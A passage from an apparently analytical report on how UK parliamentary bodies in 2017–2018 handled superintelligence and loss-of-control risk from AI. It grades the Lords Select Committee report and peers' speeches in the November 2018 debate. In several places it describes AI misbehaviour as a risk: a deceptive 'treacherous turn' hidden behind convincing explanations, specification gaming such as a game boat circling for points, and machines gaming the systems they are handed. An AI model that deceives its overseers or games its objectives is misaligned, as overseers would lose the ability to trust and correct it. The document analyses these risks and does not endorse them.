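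The other explanation is that members and witnesses thought nearer problems more pressing. The participants' agreement on narrow AI, the evidence of Wooldridge and Boden, and what Clement-Jones wrote about Hawking all directly support this. By comparison, the Commons inquiry of 2016 had no sponsors, and its members still gave general AI and the long term only three paragraphs out of 99.

But the witnesses' agreement means less than it seems to, because the organisers chose the speakers, and a panel with no advocate of the long-term case was unlikely to consider it urgent. Nobody from CSER or the Future of Humanity Institute gave oral or written evidence at either of the first two meetings, although the committee that Metcalfe chaired had named both centres in its report five months earlier. Select committees, by contrast, publish an open call for evidence, which is how Huw Price and the four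 research groups came to be heard.

The documents support the second explanation for why the group left out general AI. Sponsorship better explains the topics it covered instead, particularly trade, infrastructure and investment. Members worried only about jobs and bias would have had less reason to choose these.

In *Parliamentary Tech Champion*, a short article for the recruitment company Nash Squared in September 2022, Metcalfe (2022) praised a government paper on regulation for emphasising "the significance of not interfering too much with innovation". He also wrote about AI-generated art, quantum computing and Britain's prospects as a world leader. He mentioned no risks from AI, not even the effects on jobs and privacy that had occupied the group in 2017.

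The group is graded *set aside* because in March 2017 it decided to name strong AI and exclude it. Clement-Jones's paper has the same grade. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative peer listed as an ordinary member in 2018, told the Lords in January 2026 that the advent of superintelligence was "the most pressing issue facing humanity" (Hansard, 2026). The group's documents from 2017 and 2018 contain no contribution from him on the subject.

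## The Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, 2017–2018

On 29 June 2017, when the all-party group was partway through its first programme, the House of Lords appointed a select committee, a body with official standing, to consider "the economic, ethical and social implications of advances in artificial intelligence". Lord Clement-Jones, the all-party group's co-chair, chaired the committee, and the group's treasurer, Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, was among the other 12 members. The wording did not limit the committee to existing systems.

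The committee called for evidence on 19 July 2017 and received 223 written submissions, according to its report, *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* Between October and December it questioned 57 witnesses over 22 sessions. The report, published as HL Paper 100 on 16 April 2018, has 420 numbered paragraphs and ends with 74 conclusions and recommendations.

### Witnesses from Oxford, Cambridge and DeepMind

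At its first two meetings, the all-party group had taken no evidence from the research centres that study long-term risk. The Lords committee heard from one at its first session, when Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, appeared as director of the Future of Humanity Institute. Michael Wooldridge and Wendy Hall appeared with him. Wooldridge had told the all-party group in March that machine learning offered no route to a human-level machine. Hall, a Southampton computer scientist, was about to publish a review of the AI industry for the government.

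The Future of Humanity Institute and DeepMind also sent written evidence. CSER made two submissions, and its researchers Shahar Avin and Simon Beard made another jointly. The committee visited DeepMind's offices on 13 September, and on 16 November it went to Cambridge, where it met academics from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which studies the opportunities and risks of AI over the coming decades.

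The peers could therefore have heard the argument about superintelligence from the people who had developed it. But the report's chapter on risk cites these centres only on other dangers. It cites the Future of Humanity Institute on "spear phishing", in which a fraudster tailors an email to one victim to steal data or plant malicious software. Such emails take a lot of work to write, and the institute warned that AI could automate that work and so multiply the number of targets. The report opens with an imagined day in the life of someone surrounded by AI. A footnote there, also about fraudulent email, cites a study by the institute, CSER, OpenAI and others on the malicious uses of AI.

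The Cambridge researchers told the committee that AI researchers could be naive about how others might use their work, and suggested that about 1% of AI research, on applications with a high risk of misuse, should go unpublished. The peers put this to Mark Briers of the Alan Turing Institute, who agreed that researchers had a duty to avoid obvious misuse but preferred guidelines to fixed rules. He gave the example of 3D printing, which can produce both illegal guns and medical advances. Chris Hankin of Imperial College London also favoured guidelines. The committee did not adopt the proposal to withhold research, but recommended that universities and research councils fund AI researchers only if their funding applications show how others might misuse the work and what the applicants will do to prevent it.

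This firm recommendation follows in part from evidence given by people who study extreme risks, but it deals with misuse, in which a person directs a system to cause harm and the system works as directed. A researcher with no harmful purpose and no careless collaborators could still cause a loss of control, in which the system does not work as directed.

The other warning was about a possible "AI arms race", in which countries competing to build more sophisticated systems might disregard safety and ethics. Such competition is one of the main reasons to fear that someone would build a very powerful system before knowing how to control it. In response, the peers recommended that the government hold a global summit in London by the end of 2019 to agree a common framework for the ethical development and deployment of AI. They did not mention the systems that such a race might eventually produce.

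### Narrow AI "unless explicitly stated otherwise"

The committee distinguished narrow from general AI in three short paragraphs. Paragraph 14 describes AGI as a machine with all the intellectual capacities of a human being, which could "potentially surpass them", and then adds that it would be essentially indistinguishable from a person intellectually. A machine that surpassed human abilities would no longer fit the second description. The definition conflates AGI with superintelligence and omits the gap between them, which is the subject of most of Bostrom's argument.

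Paragraph 15 defines narrow AI in the usual way, and in paragraph 16 the peers say that "artificial intelligence" will mean narrow AI in the rest of the report unless they state otherwise. Their reasons are that recent progress had been in narrow systems, which were likely to affect people's lives most, and that there had been "little to no progress" towards AGI.

The first reason was a sensible expectation for the next five or ten years but a much less certain one for the next fifty, and the peers did not specify a period. For the second reason they cited only Wooldridge's written evidence. He was well qualified to judge, and many of his colleagues agreed with him. But he had also been a leading witness when the all-party group decided to consider only narrow AI, so two parliamentary bodies set general AI aside largely on one scientist's assessment. The peers gave no other view in that passage,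 although Bostrom had been on the same panel. They also did not mention there the surveys of experts that Owen Cotton-Barratt had described to the Commons committee the year before.

The committee's history of the field gives further grounds for scepticism. In the 1960s some researchers expected to solve machine intelligence "within a generation". In a 1973 British report, James Lighthill doubted that general-purpose AI would arrive in the twentieth century, if at all. Enthusiasm collapsed in the 1970s and again at the end of the 1980s, periods that researchers call AI winters. The peers concluded that the excitement of 2018 was unlikely to last indefinitely either.

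Failed forecasts are a better reason to distrust confident dates than to assume that the event is remote. In the same chapter, the peers note that conventional computing had long struggled to recognise objects and faces, until neural networks learned to do so within about a decade. In a footnote they acknowledge Luke Muehlhauser of the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder of research on catastrophic risks, who argued that later accounts had exaggerated the early hype and that many computer scientists of the time had made far more moderate predictions.

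The report next mentions superintelligence in paragraph 43, which covers public misconceptions about AI. Many AI researchers told the committee that Hollywood and inaccurate journalism had given people an unduly negative view of the technology. Witnesses added that this drew attention to remote threats, such as "superintelligent" AGI, and away from more immediate problems. The report cites the technology writer John Naughton and the AI researcher Toby Walsh on this point. Some witnesses feared a public backlash like the one against genetically modified crops, a concern Nick Jennings had also raised with the Commons committee in 2016.

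The peers did not accept everything these witnesses wanted. They recorded the complaint that researchers exaggerate AI's potential in order to win grants, and they told the government to explain AI's risks as well as its benefits. On superintelligence, however, they adopted the witnesses' opinion. In the report's summary, they wrote that many current hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality". They said they had discussed a world without work and machines far cleverer than people, but believed the real opportunities and risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing".

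In that sentence, its clearest statement on the subject, the committee judges how likely or how near the danger is, but does not address how bad it would be. Bostrom's case depends on both likelihood and severity, since an unlikely catastrophe can deserve more attention than an almost certain nuisance. One could reject his estimate of the likelihood or his way of weighing risks, but the committee does not explicitly do either in its summary.

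### The recommendations

None of the 74 conclusions and recommendations mentions AGI, superintelligence or loss of control. They fall under eight chapter headings.

| Chapter | Number | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging with AI | 3 | Public understanding; telling people when AI makes decisions about them |
| Designing AI | 14 | Access to data, intelligibility, prejudice, data monopolies |
| Developing AI | 15 | Investment, university spin-outs, skills, visas |
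| Working with AI | 8 | Productivity, government purchasing, jobs |
| Living with AI | 10 | Schools, public opinion, inequality |
| Healthcare and AI | 4 | NHS data and records |
| Mitigating the risks of AI | 7 | Legal liability, criminal misuse, autonomous weapons |
| Shaping AI | 13 | New public bodies, regulation, the global summit, an ethical code |

The committee made twice as many recommendations about developing the industry as about mitigating risks. The comparison is crude, because the chapter on design also deals with harms such as prejudice, but it gives a fair idea of the balance.

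Two of the committee's conclusions would matter for more powerful systems, although the peers had other reasons for them. One concerns intelligibility, meaning whether people can understand how a system reaches its decisions. The peers considered it unacceptable to deploy any system that could substantially affect someone's life unless it could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. They accepted that this might delay some uses of deep neural networks, the technique behind most recent progress in AI. Strict enforcement would have held back many powerful systems until researchers understood them better.

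The rule would still have left gaps. It applied only when someone put a system to use, but Bostrom argued that a sufficiently capable system could become dangerous while its makers were still testing it. The rule also relied on the system to generate the explanation, and a machine planning a treacherous turn would presumably give a convincing one that hid its aims.

The report also discusses legal liability. The peers could foresee AI systems making mistakes that caused harm, particularly when an algorithm "learns and evolves of its own accord". The Commons committee had treated this feature in 2016 as a problem of verification, but the Lords report treated it as a question of who should be liable. Chris Reed, a law professor at Queen Mary University of London, was confident that the courts would always reach a decision on liability. Karen Yeung, then at King's College London, replied in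 effect that by the time a court had done so "somebody will have been harmed already". The committee asked the Law Commission, which reviews the law for the government, to consider whether the existing rules were adequate.

Both lawyers were discussing accidents such as a car crash or a wrong diagnosis, after which there would still be courts and someone to sue. Liability is a reasonable remedy for such accidents and can make companies more careful, but it would be no remedy for an existential catastrophe.

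### "Hurt, destroy or deceive"

The committee's best-known proposal was a voluntary ethical code for organisations that develop or use AI, based on five principles. In the first four, the peers proposed that:

1. developers should build AI for the common good and the benefit of humanity;
2. AI should operate on principles of intelligibility and fairness;
3. nobody should use AI to diminish the data rights or privacy of individuals, families or communities;
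4. all citizens should have the right to an education that lets them flourish alongside AI.

The fifth principle is that people should never vest in AI "the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings". On its own, this sounds like a response to fears of a machine takeover. The peers did not explain it, so readers have to infer its purpose from the rest of the report.

The words "hurt" and "destroy" probably refer to weapons. The peers devoted 13 paragraphs to autonomous weapons, and their strongest criticism of the government in that chapter was of its definition. Under the Ministry of Defence's definition, an autonomous system had to be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". The ministry said that Britain had no such weapons and did not intend to develop them. Noel Sharkey, who had also given evidence to the all-party group, told the committee that this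 definition set the bar so high that it was effectively meaningless. Other governments, including those of the United States, France and the Netherlands, defined autonomous weapons as those that choose or attack targets without human intervention.

The committee recommended that, within eight months, Britain adopt a definition of "autonomous" similar to that of other countries, and it took no position on an international ban. Taken literally, however, the fifth principle would ban any weapon that decides for itself to kill. Its effect would have depended on the definition, because a government that kept the ministry's meaning of "autonomous" could have accepted the principle and still used weapons that most of its allies would call autonomous.

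The word "deceive" makes little sense in a rule about weapons, but it fits the report's concerns about consumers and voters. The report opens with an imagined day that includes a bank employee called Sarah who turns out to be software and a fabricated video of an MP. Later the peers asked the government and Ofcom, the communications regulator, to commission research into AI's effects on the media and to look for ways to counter its use to mislead the public. The chatbot that lets a customer believe it is human is a better example of AI deceiving people than the video, because the person who fabricates a video does the deceiving and the software has no autonomous power to do so.

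The fifth principle could also apply to superintelligence, but it would offer little protection against it. It is a rule against giving AI a certain kind of power, whereas in Bostrom's argument the system acquires that power for itself. The word "deceive" happens to describe his treacherous turn, but engineers would have to be able to detect deception to prevent one, and the committee did not recommend research into how they might do so. Given how the summary treats superintelligence, the peers are very unlikely to have had it in mind. They were probably thinking of weapons, and added deception because of chatbots and fake videos.

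The code would have had no legal force at first, though the peers thought it might later form the basis of legislation. They suggested that a body such as the new Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation could check whether organisations followed the code and, in extreme cases, withdraw its seal of approval.

### Ministers and the new bodies

By the time the committee reported, the government had already chosen the institutions that would deal with AI. The review that Wendy Hall had mentioned appeared on 15 October 2017. She wrote it with Jérôme Pesenti, then chief executive of the company BenevolentAI, and their 18 recommendations were about making Britain the best place in the world for AI businesses. They dealt with skills, the adoption of AI, data and research capacity. The government responded in its Industrial Strategy white paper of 27 November, which announced several bodies:

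- the AI Council, led by industry, to promote AI across the economy;
- the Office for AI, a team of civil servants shared between two departments;
- the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, to advise the government on the ethical, safe and innovative use of data and AI.

The Alan Turing Institute also became the national research centre for AI.

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation was the closest of these to the standing commission that MPs had recommended in 2016. Matt Hancock, the digital minister, told the peers that it would not be a regulator but would bring together technical experts and ethicists "who understand what should be done". He compared it to the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, the regulator that grew out of the Warnock inquiry, which several witnesses had recommended to the MPs as a model.

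Hancock also gave a sound reason for keeping the new centre separate from the Turing Institute, where the MPs had wanted to put their commission. The government wanted the institute to accept sponsorship from industry and develop AI for companies, so it should not also be the body "that does the thinking on the ethics".

The centre's remit, as Hancock described it, was to develop and publicise an ethical framework, advocate the benefits of the technology, recommend policy changes, promote standards for data use, and develop "data trusts", agreements that let organisations share data safely. It did not include monitoring how capable AI was becoming or advising on its long-term future. Huw Price had predicted this kind of omission in his evidence to the MPs.

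The peers could have added the missing task by asking the centre to report every few years on progress towards general AI. Their report gives the centre much extra work, including guidance on intelligible systems, a search for gaps in regulation, advice to researchers on misuse, and the ethical code. Hancock had warned them against overloading it at the start, saying that he did not want to end up "trying to boil the ocean". One more request would not have overloaded the centre, and it would have obliged ministers to say whether they agreed.

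Ministers could reply to all 74 of the report's points without taking a position on AGI or loss of control. The government responded in June 2018, and AI Standards Hub's *AI in the UK* lists the response among official policy documents. Peers debated the report on 19 November 2018, and the Lords Liaison Committee, which oversees the House's select committees, published a follow-up in December 2020. Follow-up inquiries mainly check what has become of the original recommendations, none of which concerned superintelligence.

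### Were the priorities right?

Few people at the time seem to have found the committee's choice of subjects strange. Artificial Lawyer's *UK's House of Lords Publishes Landmark Report on AI Impact* (2018) said that no one following the debate would be surprised that the report "understandably sticks to the main themes of jobs and ethics". In UK Parliament's *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee* (2018), Clement-Jones said Britain had an opportunity to shape AI for the public's benefit and lead other countries on ethics.

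There is a good case for the committee's focus on existing systems. Companies were already using AI to sort job applicants, set prices and handle medical records, and people whom these systems treated unfairly had little means of redress. A select committee is most effective when it can tell a particular body what to do and by when, as the peers did with NHS data and the definition of autonomous weapons. Such recommendations are hard to write for a machine that nobody knows how to build. Even for existing systems, the peers noted that few witnesses who wanted new regulation could say what it should contain. Warnings about superintelligence might also have damaged the committee's credibility with ministers and companies, whose cooperation it needed. Some of what it asked for, such as more intelligible systems and funding rules to prevent misuse, would help whether or not AGI was close.

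The most serious objection is that the committee was more certain about the distant future than its own report justified. The peers call the pace of AI's growth "unpredictable" in paragraph 367, and accept in paragraph 49 that nobody can know with certainty what shape the technology will take. If the future is that uncertain, they had grounds for saying that superintelligence was not their priority, but weaker grounds for saying that fears of it were out of kilter with reality. Cotton-Barratt's 2016 advice to the Commons, to write rules that would survive radical improvements, would have suited them well.

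The committee's division of AI into narrow and general also made general AI easier to put off, because all existing systems were narrow and general AI seemed remote. Rodolfo Rosini had argued to the all-party group in 2017 that systems would instead become steadily more flexible. Peers heard a similar account in January 2026, in a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI Debate* (2026). The crossbencher Lord Tarassenko recommended a definition from Google DeepMind that ranks AI on five levels relative to human abilities, from unskilled people at the bottom to superintelligence at the top. A committee using such a scale would have to ask how far AI had advanced and how fast, even if it had not advanced far by 2018.

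In the committee's defence, it had three months of hearings, and a second inquiry could take up the long term. But if the peers meant to leave the subject to others, they could have recommended that someone look at it.

The report's grade is *set aside*. The peers named superintelligent machines in the summary to direct attention to more ordinary risks, and they made 74 recommendations, none of them for action on superintelligence. Their work on autonomous weapons gets no grade because it concerned who decides to use force. The Lords committee came close to dismissing the idea of superintelligence, even though it had questioned Bostrom in person. In 2016 the Commons committee had at least quoted Stephen Hawking's warning against dismissing it.

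## The Lords debate of 19 November 2018

The House of Lords debated the report of its Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on Monday 19 November 2018, seven months after the committee reported. The debate was on a take-note motion, and peers who had not sat on the committee could respond to the report in the chamber. The committee had received the government's response on 28 June, and UK Parliament's *Government responds to report by Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) promised a debate to follow. The debate is the ninth item in that day's record in Hansard (2018).

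Parallel Parliament's (2018) transcript of the debate covers about three and a half hours and 22 speakers, including Lord Henley, the business minister who replied. Lord Stevenson of Balmacara, who closed for Labour, said he was pleased that 13 of the 20 peers who spoke before him had not been on the committee. The number was 12 according to the membership list in the House of Lords report.

By a generous count, eight of the 22 speakers touched on AGI, machines that surpass people, or loss of control. Only five spoke of machines equalling or outdoing human intelligence. The other three mentioned related fears, such as forecasts of doom or people becoming slaves to their technology. The eight do not include Baroness Grender, who complained about a *Daily Mail* headline on killer robots, or Lord Browne of Ladyton, who spoke only about autonomous weapons. The table includes Browne for comparison.

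| Speaker | Minutes | What he said that bears on the subject | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lord Clement-Jones (Liberal Democrat) | 12 | The committee did not share Elon Musk's view | Set aside |
| Steven Croft, Bishop of Oxford | 6 | AGI is probably more than a generation away | Set aside |
| Lord Reid of Cardowan (Labour) | 11 | Unpredictable software needs a responsible human | Pressed |
| Lord Browne of Ladyton (Labour) | 9 | People must keep control of weapons | None |
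| Lord Giddens (Labour) | 10 | General AI will never happen | Set aside |
| Lord Rees of Ludlow (crossbench) | 10 | Faster-thinking machines might gain advantages over people | Mentioned |
| Earl of Erroll (crossbench) | 9 | Machines may game the systems that people hand over to them | Mentioned |
| Lord Suri (Conservative) | 5 | Films have taught the public to mistrust AI | Set aside |
| Viscount Hanworth (Labour) | 8 | The main hazards are familiar ones | Set aside |

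The minutes given are for whole speeches, and most of these men spent only a sentence or two on the subject. Speakers spent the rest of the afternoon on jobs, skills, visas, investment and NHS data. DeepMind's stated goal was to "solve intelligence", but it came up largely because Google was absorbing its health business, a point five speakers raised.

### "Not of the school of Elon Musk"

Clement-Jones opened by describing a media background of "lurid forecasts of doom and destruction" and blind optimism. He said the committee was "certainly not of the school of Elon Musk", but it did not share the blind optimism either. Based on the evidence it had received, it believed that the risks of AI could be avoided or their impact reduced. In an article for PoliticsHome the same day, he contrasted Musk, who thought AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons, with Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, who was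 excited by its progress.

The committee had good evidence that people could reduce the risks it had studied, such as prejudiced data and lost jobs. Clement-Jones extended that confidence to AI's risks in general, although the report had not examined the argument about superintelligence, and taking a position halfway between two billionaires' views did not assess either view. In his closing speech he said he repeated to himself almost daily that AI should be "our servant not our master", by which he meant designing it for ethics, accountability and intelligibility so that the public would go on trusting it.

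Croft told the House that when he first took up the subject, he lay awake worrying about the distant future of "conscious machines, killer robots and artificial general intelligence", risks he described as "probably more than a generation away". Once the inquiry was under way, the present-day problems of political advertising, lost jobs and the covert collection of personal data kept him awake instead. His usual image of AI had changed from the Terminator to a virtual supermarket loyalty card that silently gathers data.

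Croft's estimate for AGI was reasonable by the standards of the time, but he gave the same date for conscious machines and for weapons that pick their own targets. Bostrom's argument doesn't require machines to be conscious, and such weapons were much less than a generation away. Clement-Jones had told the House half an hour earlier that Britain appeared to be developing autonomous drone weapons. Croft did not say that any witness had talked him out of his first fear. Nearer dangers had taken its place, which is a reason for a legislator to change priorities but not evidence that the fear was mistaken. He asked the government to affirm the committee's five principles and called for a public debate on what it means to be human in the age of AI (Church in Parliament, *Bishop of Oxford calls for vigorous public debate*, 2018).

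Giddens, a sociologist who had also sat on the committee, went much further than either. He agreed with the report that progress in deep neural networks was not progress towards general AI. He then added that there were "good logical reasons why this will never happen", which would remove any need to worry about general AI, but he did not say what those reasons were. Earlier in the speech he had marvelled at DeepMind's defeat of Ke Jie, the world's best Go player, in matches that 280 million people watched in China, and he expected the global race for pre-eminence to advance the technology rapidly.

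Suri, by contrast, blamed films from *The Terminator* to the *Avengers* series, which he said show AI "getting out of control and surpassing its creators". He hoped that the committee's report would help to give AI a more positive image.

Hanworth argued his case more fully than any of them. He said that Alan Turing's idea of a machine that could pass for a human being had bred a fear that "impersonal and malign forces" would manipulate people. He thought the hazards came from officials who could not handle numbers. One example was school league tables, which are used to measure quality by adding up unlike quantities with arbitrary weights. He recalled that the NHS had paid an American company a large sum for a patient records system that never worked, and predicted a similar fiasco in the tax authority's move to digital returns. He also wondered whether some decision-makers could pass an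 inverse Turing test by showing that they were not robots.

He concluded that the main hazards of AI were "both familiar and mundane", almost the word the committee had used, and that the remedy was better mathematical education. His examples are real and support the claim that people misuse computers they do not understand, but they all concern systems that did too little or that people trusted too much. They cannot show what would happen if a system worked extremely well at the wrong task.

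### What Lord Rees said, and did not say

Rees was a founder of CSER, so people might have expected him to argue the opposite. Several members of the committee were in the chamber when he spoke. A critic writing for the think tank The Entrepreneurs Network had told the committee to keep an open mind about AI's long-term impact and suggested that its members talk to Rees.

Rees spent ten of his twelve paragraphs on nearer-term issues. He argued that people given a prison sentence, a recommendation for surgery or a poor credit rating should be able to learn the reasons and contest them, even if machines make better decisions on average. He worried about fake videos and about strangers using face recognition in restaurants. He wanted governments to tax the wealth of the digital revolution and spend it on many more carers for the old, the young and the sick. His only question to the minister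 was whether the earnings of robots could pay for Scandinavian levels of welfare.

He also described the study of malicious uses of AI that the committee had cited in a footnote. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, considered how criminals, terrorists and governments might turn AI against others. Its 26 authors sorted the threats into three domains:

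- in digital security, attackers could automate hacking, or use synthetic speech to impersonate someone the victim trusts;
- in physical security, attackers could direct swarms of small drones that no human team could steer, or make driverless cars crash;
- in political security, governments could analyse mass surveillance data, and propagandists could tailor messages or doctor videos.

Rees summarised all three and correctly told the House that the focus was on the near term. Brundage and colleagues considered only deliberate harm from technologies that existed or were plausible within five years, leaving unintended harm to the separate field of AI safety. They also excluded a "race to the bottom" on safety between competing developers, and wars that ever-faster autonomous weapons might push out of control, though they called such threats "real, important, and urgent". So the only work from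 the Oxford and Cambridge centres that peers heard about in any detail had deliberately excluded loss of control.

Brundage and colleagues cited a survey that Rees did not mention. Nearly all the AI researchers surveyed expected machines eventually to outperform humans at every task it covered, and most thought this would more likely than not happen within fifty years. The survey is compatible with Croft's "more than a generation" but not with Giddens's "never".

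He turned only at the end to machines that might outdo people. He said that present systems learn from millions of games or images, with a quick reward for each success. To learn about human behaviour, a machine would have to watch actual people in real homes and workplaces, and it would be "bewildered" by the slowness of real life. He said that perhaps nobody would ever overcome this barrier, but that if somebody did, the machines' "far faster 'thoughts' and reactions could then give them advantages over us".

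Rees then contrasted two opinions on the pace of AI progress. DeepMind's staff had become more optimistic after AlphaGo Zero, a successor to the program that beat Lee Sedol, reached a goal years earlier than they had expected. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who created the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thought that such projections would remain science fiction for a long time. Robohub's *Rodney Brooks on the future of robotics and AI* (2018) lists four essays that Brooks had published that July under the title *Steps Toward Super Intelligence*, including one on problems to work on now. Rees did not choose between the two opinions, and said only that it was crucial to be aware of AI's potential.

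Rees had been bolder in print. In *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future* (2015), he wrote that experts disagreed about the rate of travel but not the direction, and that few doubted machines would surpass more and more human abilities. Without that explanation, peers could easily have taken the contrast between DeepMind and Brooks as a disagreement about whether this would happen at all, rather than when. He also wrote in the essay that "many of us" think the field needs guidelines for responsible innovation, which he changed to "many experts" in the Lords. After the release of ChatGPT, he wrote in The Independent that machines would probably achieve dominance in a post-human era.

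Lord Brooke of Alverthorpe, a Labour peer, said he had read an outline of Rees's work on the prospects for humanity and that Rees "did not say a great deal on that today". Rees gave no reason for his restraint. He may have thought that a debate on a report about existing AI was the wrong occasion, or that peers would listen more readily to a scientist who talked about care homes. Rees was the member best placed to press the subject, but he only mentioned it. He came close to making a request when he mentioned the call for guidelines, but he attributed it to others and did not put it to the minister. He had another opportunity later, when he worked on the Lords committee on extreme risks.

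### Lord Reid and the problem of goals

Reid, a former Home Secretary who had been Defence Secretary just before Browne, gave the speech that came nearest to the technical argument. He believed that machine learning called for a "watershed" in how people think about software, and gave several reasons:

1. Makers once built machines to do specific tasks within set limits. The new systems are largely opaque, and nobody can predict with certainty what they will do in all circumstances.
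2. They may act like people, but their motivations are "entirely non-human", and in that sense they are alien beings.
3. Companies profit from making them sound human and sympathetic. A recorded voice that apologises for a late train is not sorry, and neither is the company that uses it.
4. When something goes wrong, nobody can meaningfully punish the machine, and everyone who made, sold or used it has a motive to blame somebody else.

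He also told the House about specification gaming, in which a system solves the problem its makers set in a way they never intended. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a boat in a racing video game. The designers rewarded the boat with points, and it learned to collect the most by circling in a harbour for ever, repeatedly catching fire and never finishing the race. The designers had wrongly assumed that scoring points meant winning.

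This is an example, visible on a screen, of the second step in Bostrom's argument, the badly stated goal. Peers were hearing about the problem early. *Specification gaming examples in AI* (Krakovna, 2018) had listed cases that April, but *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a general introduction from DeepMind, did not appear until two years later. Reid expected driverless cars to develop bad behaviour in the same way from the goals that people gave them. He thought it far harder to express an idea such as "the public good" in a machine's goals than to make the machine intelligent. His view is also close to Bostrom's first step, since it treats intelligence and good aims as separate achievements.

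Reid looked ahead to a time when "machine intelligence may exceed human intelligence" and argued that people should still be responsible. He said a machine might one day have the legal status of a company or a child, but never that of a responsible adult. To ensure this, he wanted an audit trail, which he called "trustable software". The idea came from a white paper by his institute at University College London and the company Codethink, according to ISRS's *Lord Reid calls for a Trustable Process for AI Software* (2018). Anyone investigating a failure should be able to find out who wrote, tested and deployed the code, when, why and against what specification. Auditors already make this possible for company accounts, and regulators for medicines. He pointed out that most software comes with a disclaimer that it may not be fit for any purpose. He suggested a law modelled on the GDPR, the European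 data protection regulation, to tie each active learning system to a human controller.

The scheme's main benefit against the danger he described would come before an accident, because people who must put their names to a system have a reason to test it. An investigation of the boat would have found its designer and the faulty score only after the boat had caught fire. The scheme is weaker against Bostrom's treacherous turn, because making a machine "subordinate in responsibility to a human controller", in Reid's phrase, determines who is legally responsible for the machine but does not give the controller the power to stop it.

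Reid's speech is still graded *pressed*, the only one of the 22 with that grade. He described systems that act against their makers' intentions, warned about "ceding control" to them, and asked for a specific change in law and practice. His request did not single out superintelligence, so the grade is based on loss of control in a fairly everyday form.

Erroll took up Reid's description of an alien mind and gave a comic example. In it, a computer asked to solve the NHS's funding problem recommends more smoking. Smokers pay far more in tobacco tax than their final illnesses cost, they die earlier and need less care at the end of life, and smoking reduces obesity by suppressing the appetite. Erroll left the House to decide whether this was sociopathic or merely logical. He did not connect it with Reid's specification gaming, but the mistake is the same as in the boat example, since whoever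 set the goal forgot to specify that the patients' lives mattered.

He added that machines were probably intelligent enough to start gaming the system, and that this became more likely "the more control that we hand over to make our lives easier". This is a good, short description of how people can lose control passively. He recommended the report on malicious use to other peers but asked the minister for nothing, so his grade is *mentioned*.

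Reid, Erroll and Rees together made most of the case that the committee had set aside. Reid and Erroll explained why a machine's goals might go wrong, and Rees explained why a machine that thinks faster than people might have an advantage over them. Nobody connected the two arguments. Rees's speech alone gave peers no reason to think that fast machines would have harmful goals, and Reid's alone left them free to assume that people could always switch off faulty machines.

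### Lord Browne on autonomous weapons

Browne spoke only about weapons, so his speech is not graded. But of the other speakers, only Rees had closer dealings with CSER at the time. Browne advised the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that was starting to work with CSER, and he had met CSER's researchers the week before.

Browne spoke about the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty against weapons that cause excessive suffering. Its members had asked a group of government experts to consider lethal autonomous weapons, and the group held two sessions in 2018, as the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) records. Browne said that nearly every delegate agreed that people should keep ultimate control of weapons, but that the group could not agree on a definition and recommended only that it meet again. He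 wanted the treaty's members, who were meeting in Geneva later that week, to begin proper negotiations.

Browne took much of this from the arms control movement. Several of his sentences closely follow *Addressing the Risks of Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a statement the American Arms Control Association issued in September 2018, including its judgement that "the time for discussion is over". The statement was aimed chiefly at Washington, and Browne adapted its case to Britain, quoting Shahar Avin of CSER, who thought that Britain's top AI researchers made it the best candidate to lead the talks.

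Like the committee, he wanted Britain to drop the Ministry of Defence's definition of an autonomous weapon. According to Article 36's *Shifting definitions?*, that definition had left the country unable to contribute much in Geneva. In June 2018 the government told the Lords committee that it had "no plans to change" the definition, according to UNA-UK, which campaigns in Britain in support of the United Nations.

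Browne also backed the committee's suggestion that the Lords hold a full inquiry into the subject, and wanted a public conversation that went beyond soldiers and experts. He predicted that the expert discussion in Geneva would never end, and eight years later it is still going on. The expert group's current mandate expires at the end of 2026 (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 2025), and there is still no common definition of these weapons (Finnish Institute of International Affairs, *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, 2026). France and Germany, the partners Browne had in mind, eventually joined 40 other states in saying that they were ready to negotiate, but Britain did not sign the statement (Article 36, *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*).

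### The minister's reply

Henley spoke for 20 minutes and said at the start that he could not answer every point. He arranged his reply under four headings: access to data and public trust, skills, help for British AI research, and support for the uptake of AI, which included governance and ethics. He took the headings from the Hall–Pesenti review, which dealt with how to help the AI industry grow. He could answer peers' points about control only under the fourth heading.

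Henley did take up one remark by Rees, who had warned the House not to underestimate the change AI could bring. Rees had said that few people 20 years earlier foresaw how smartphones would change daily life, and that it would be "rash to predict how transformative AI could be" in the next 20. Henley agreed that prediction was rash and said the country should therefore be ready for "a whole range of possibilities" over the next 20 or 30 years. Taken at face value, that was a better principle than anything in the committee's summary, because the range would include machines more capable than people. But his examples of preparation were the industrial strategy and the review of the AI industry, and he used the word "risk" in his speech only about jobs that automation might replace.

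He grouped Reid and Croft under ethics with two peers who had spoken about health data. He called liability "the crucial question" and said that the new Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation would advise on it. The government had not yet published its response to the consultation on the centre's role, and he expected the centre's operating strategy the following spring. He did not comment on Reid's audit trail or on a GDPR for learning systems, or say whether the government accepted the five principles that Croft had asked it to affirm.

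He then warned against regulating too soon. He said that when the motor car appeared, governments thought it best to have a man with a red flag walk in front, and dropped the idea once they saw that it held the industry back. The comparison is a fair warning against rules that make a technology useless, but it assumes that society can tolerate accidents and learn from them. That was true of cars, but people who fear losing control of AI deny that it is true of AI. No one in the debate had proposed a rule like the red flag. Reid's scheme was more like a number plate, which links a car to a person responsible for it and did the motor industry no harm.

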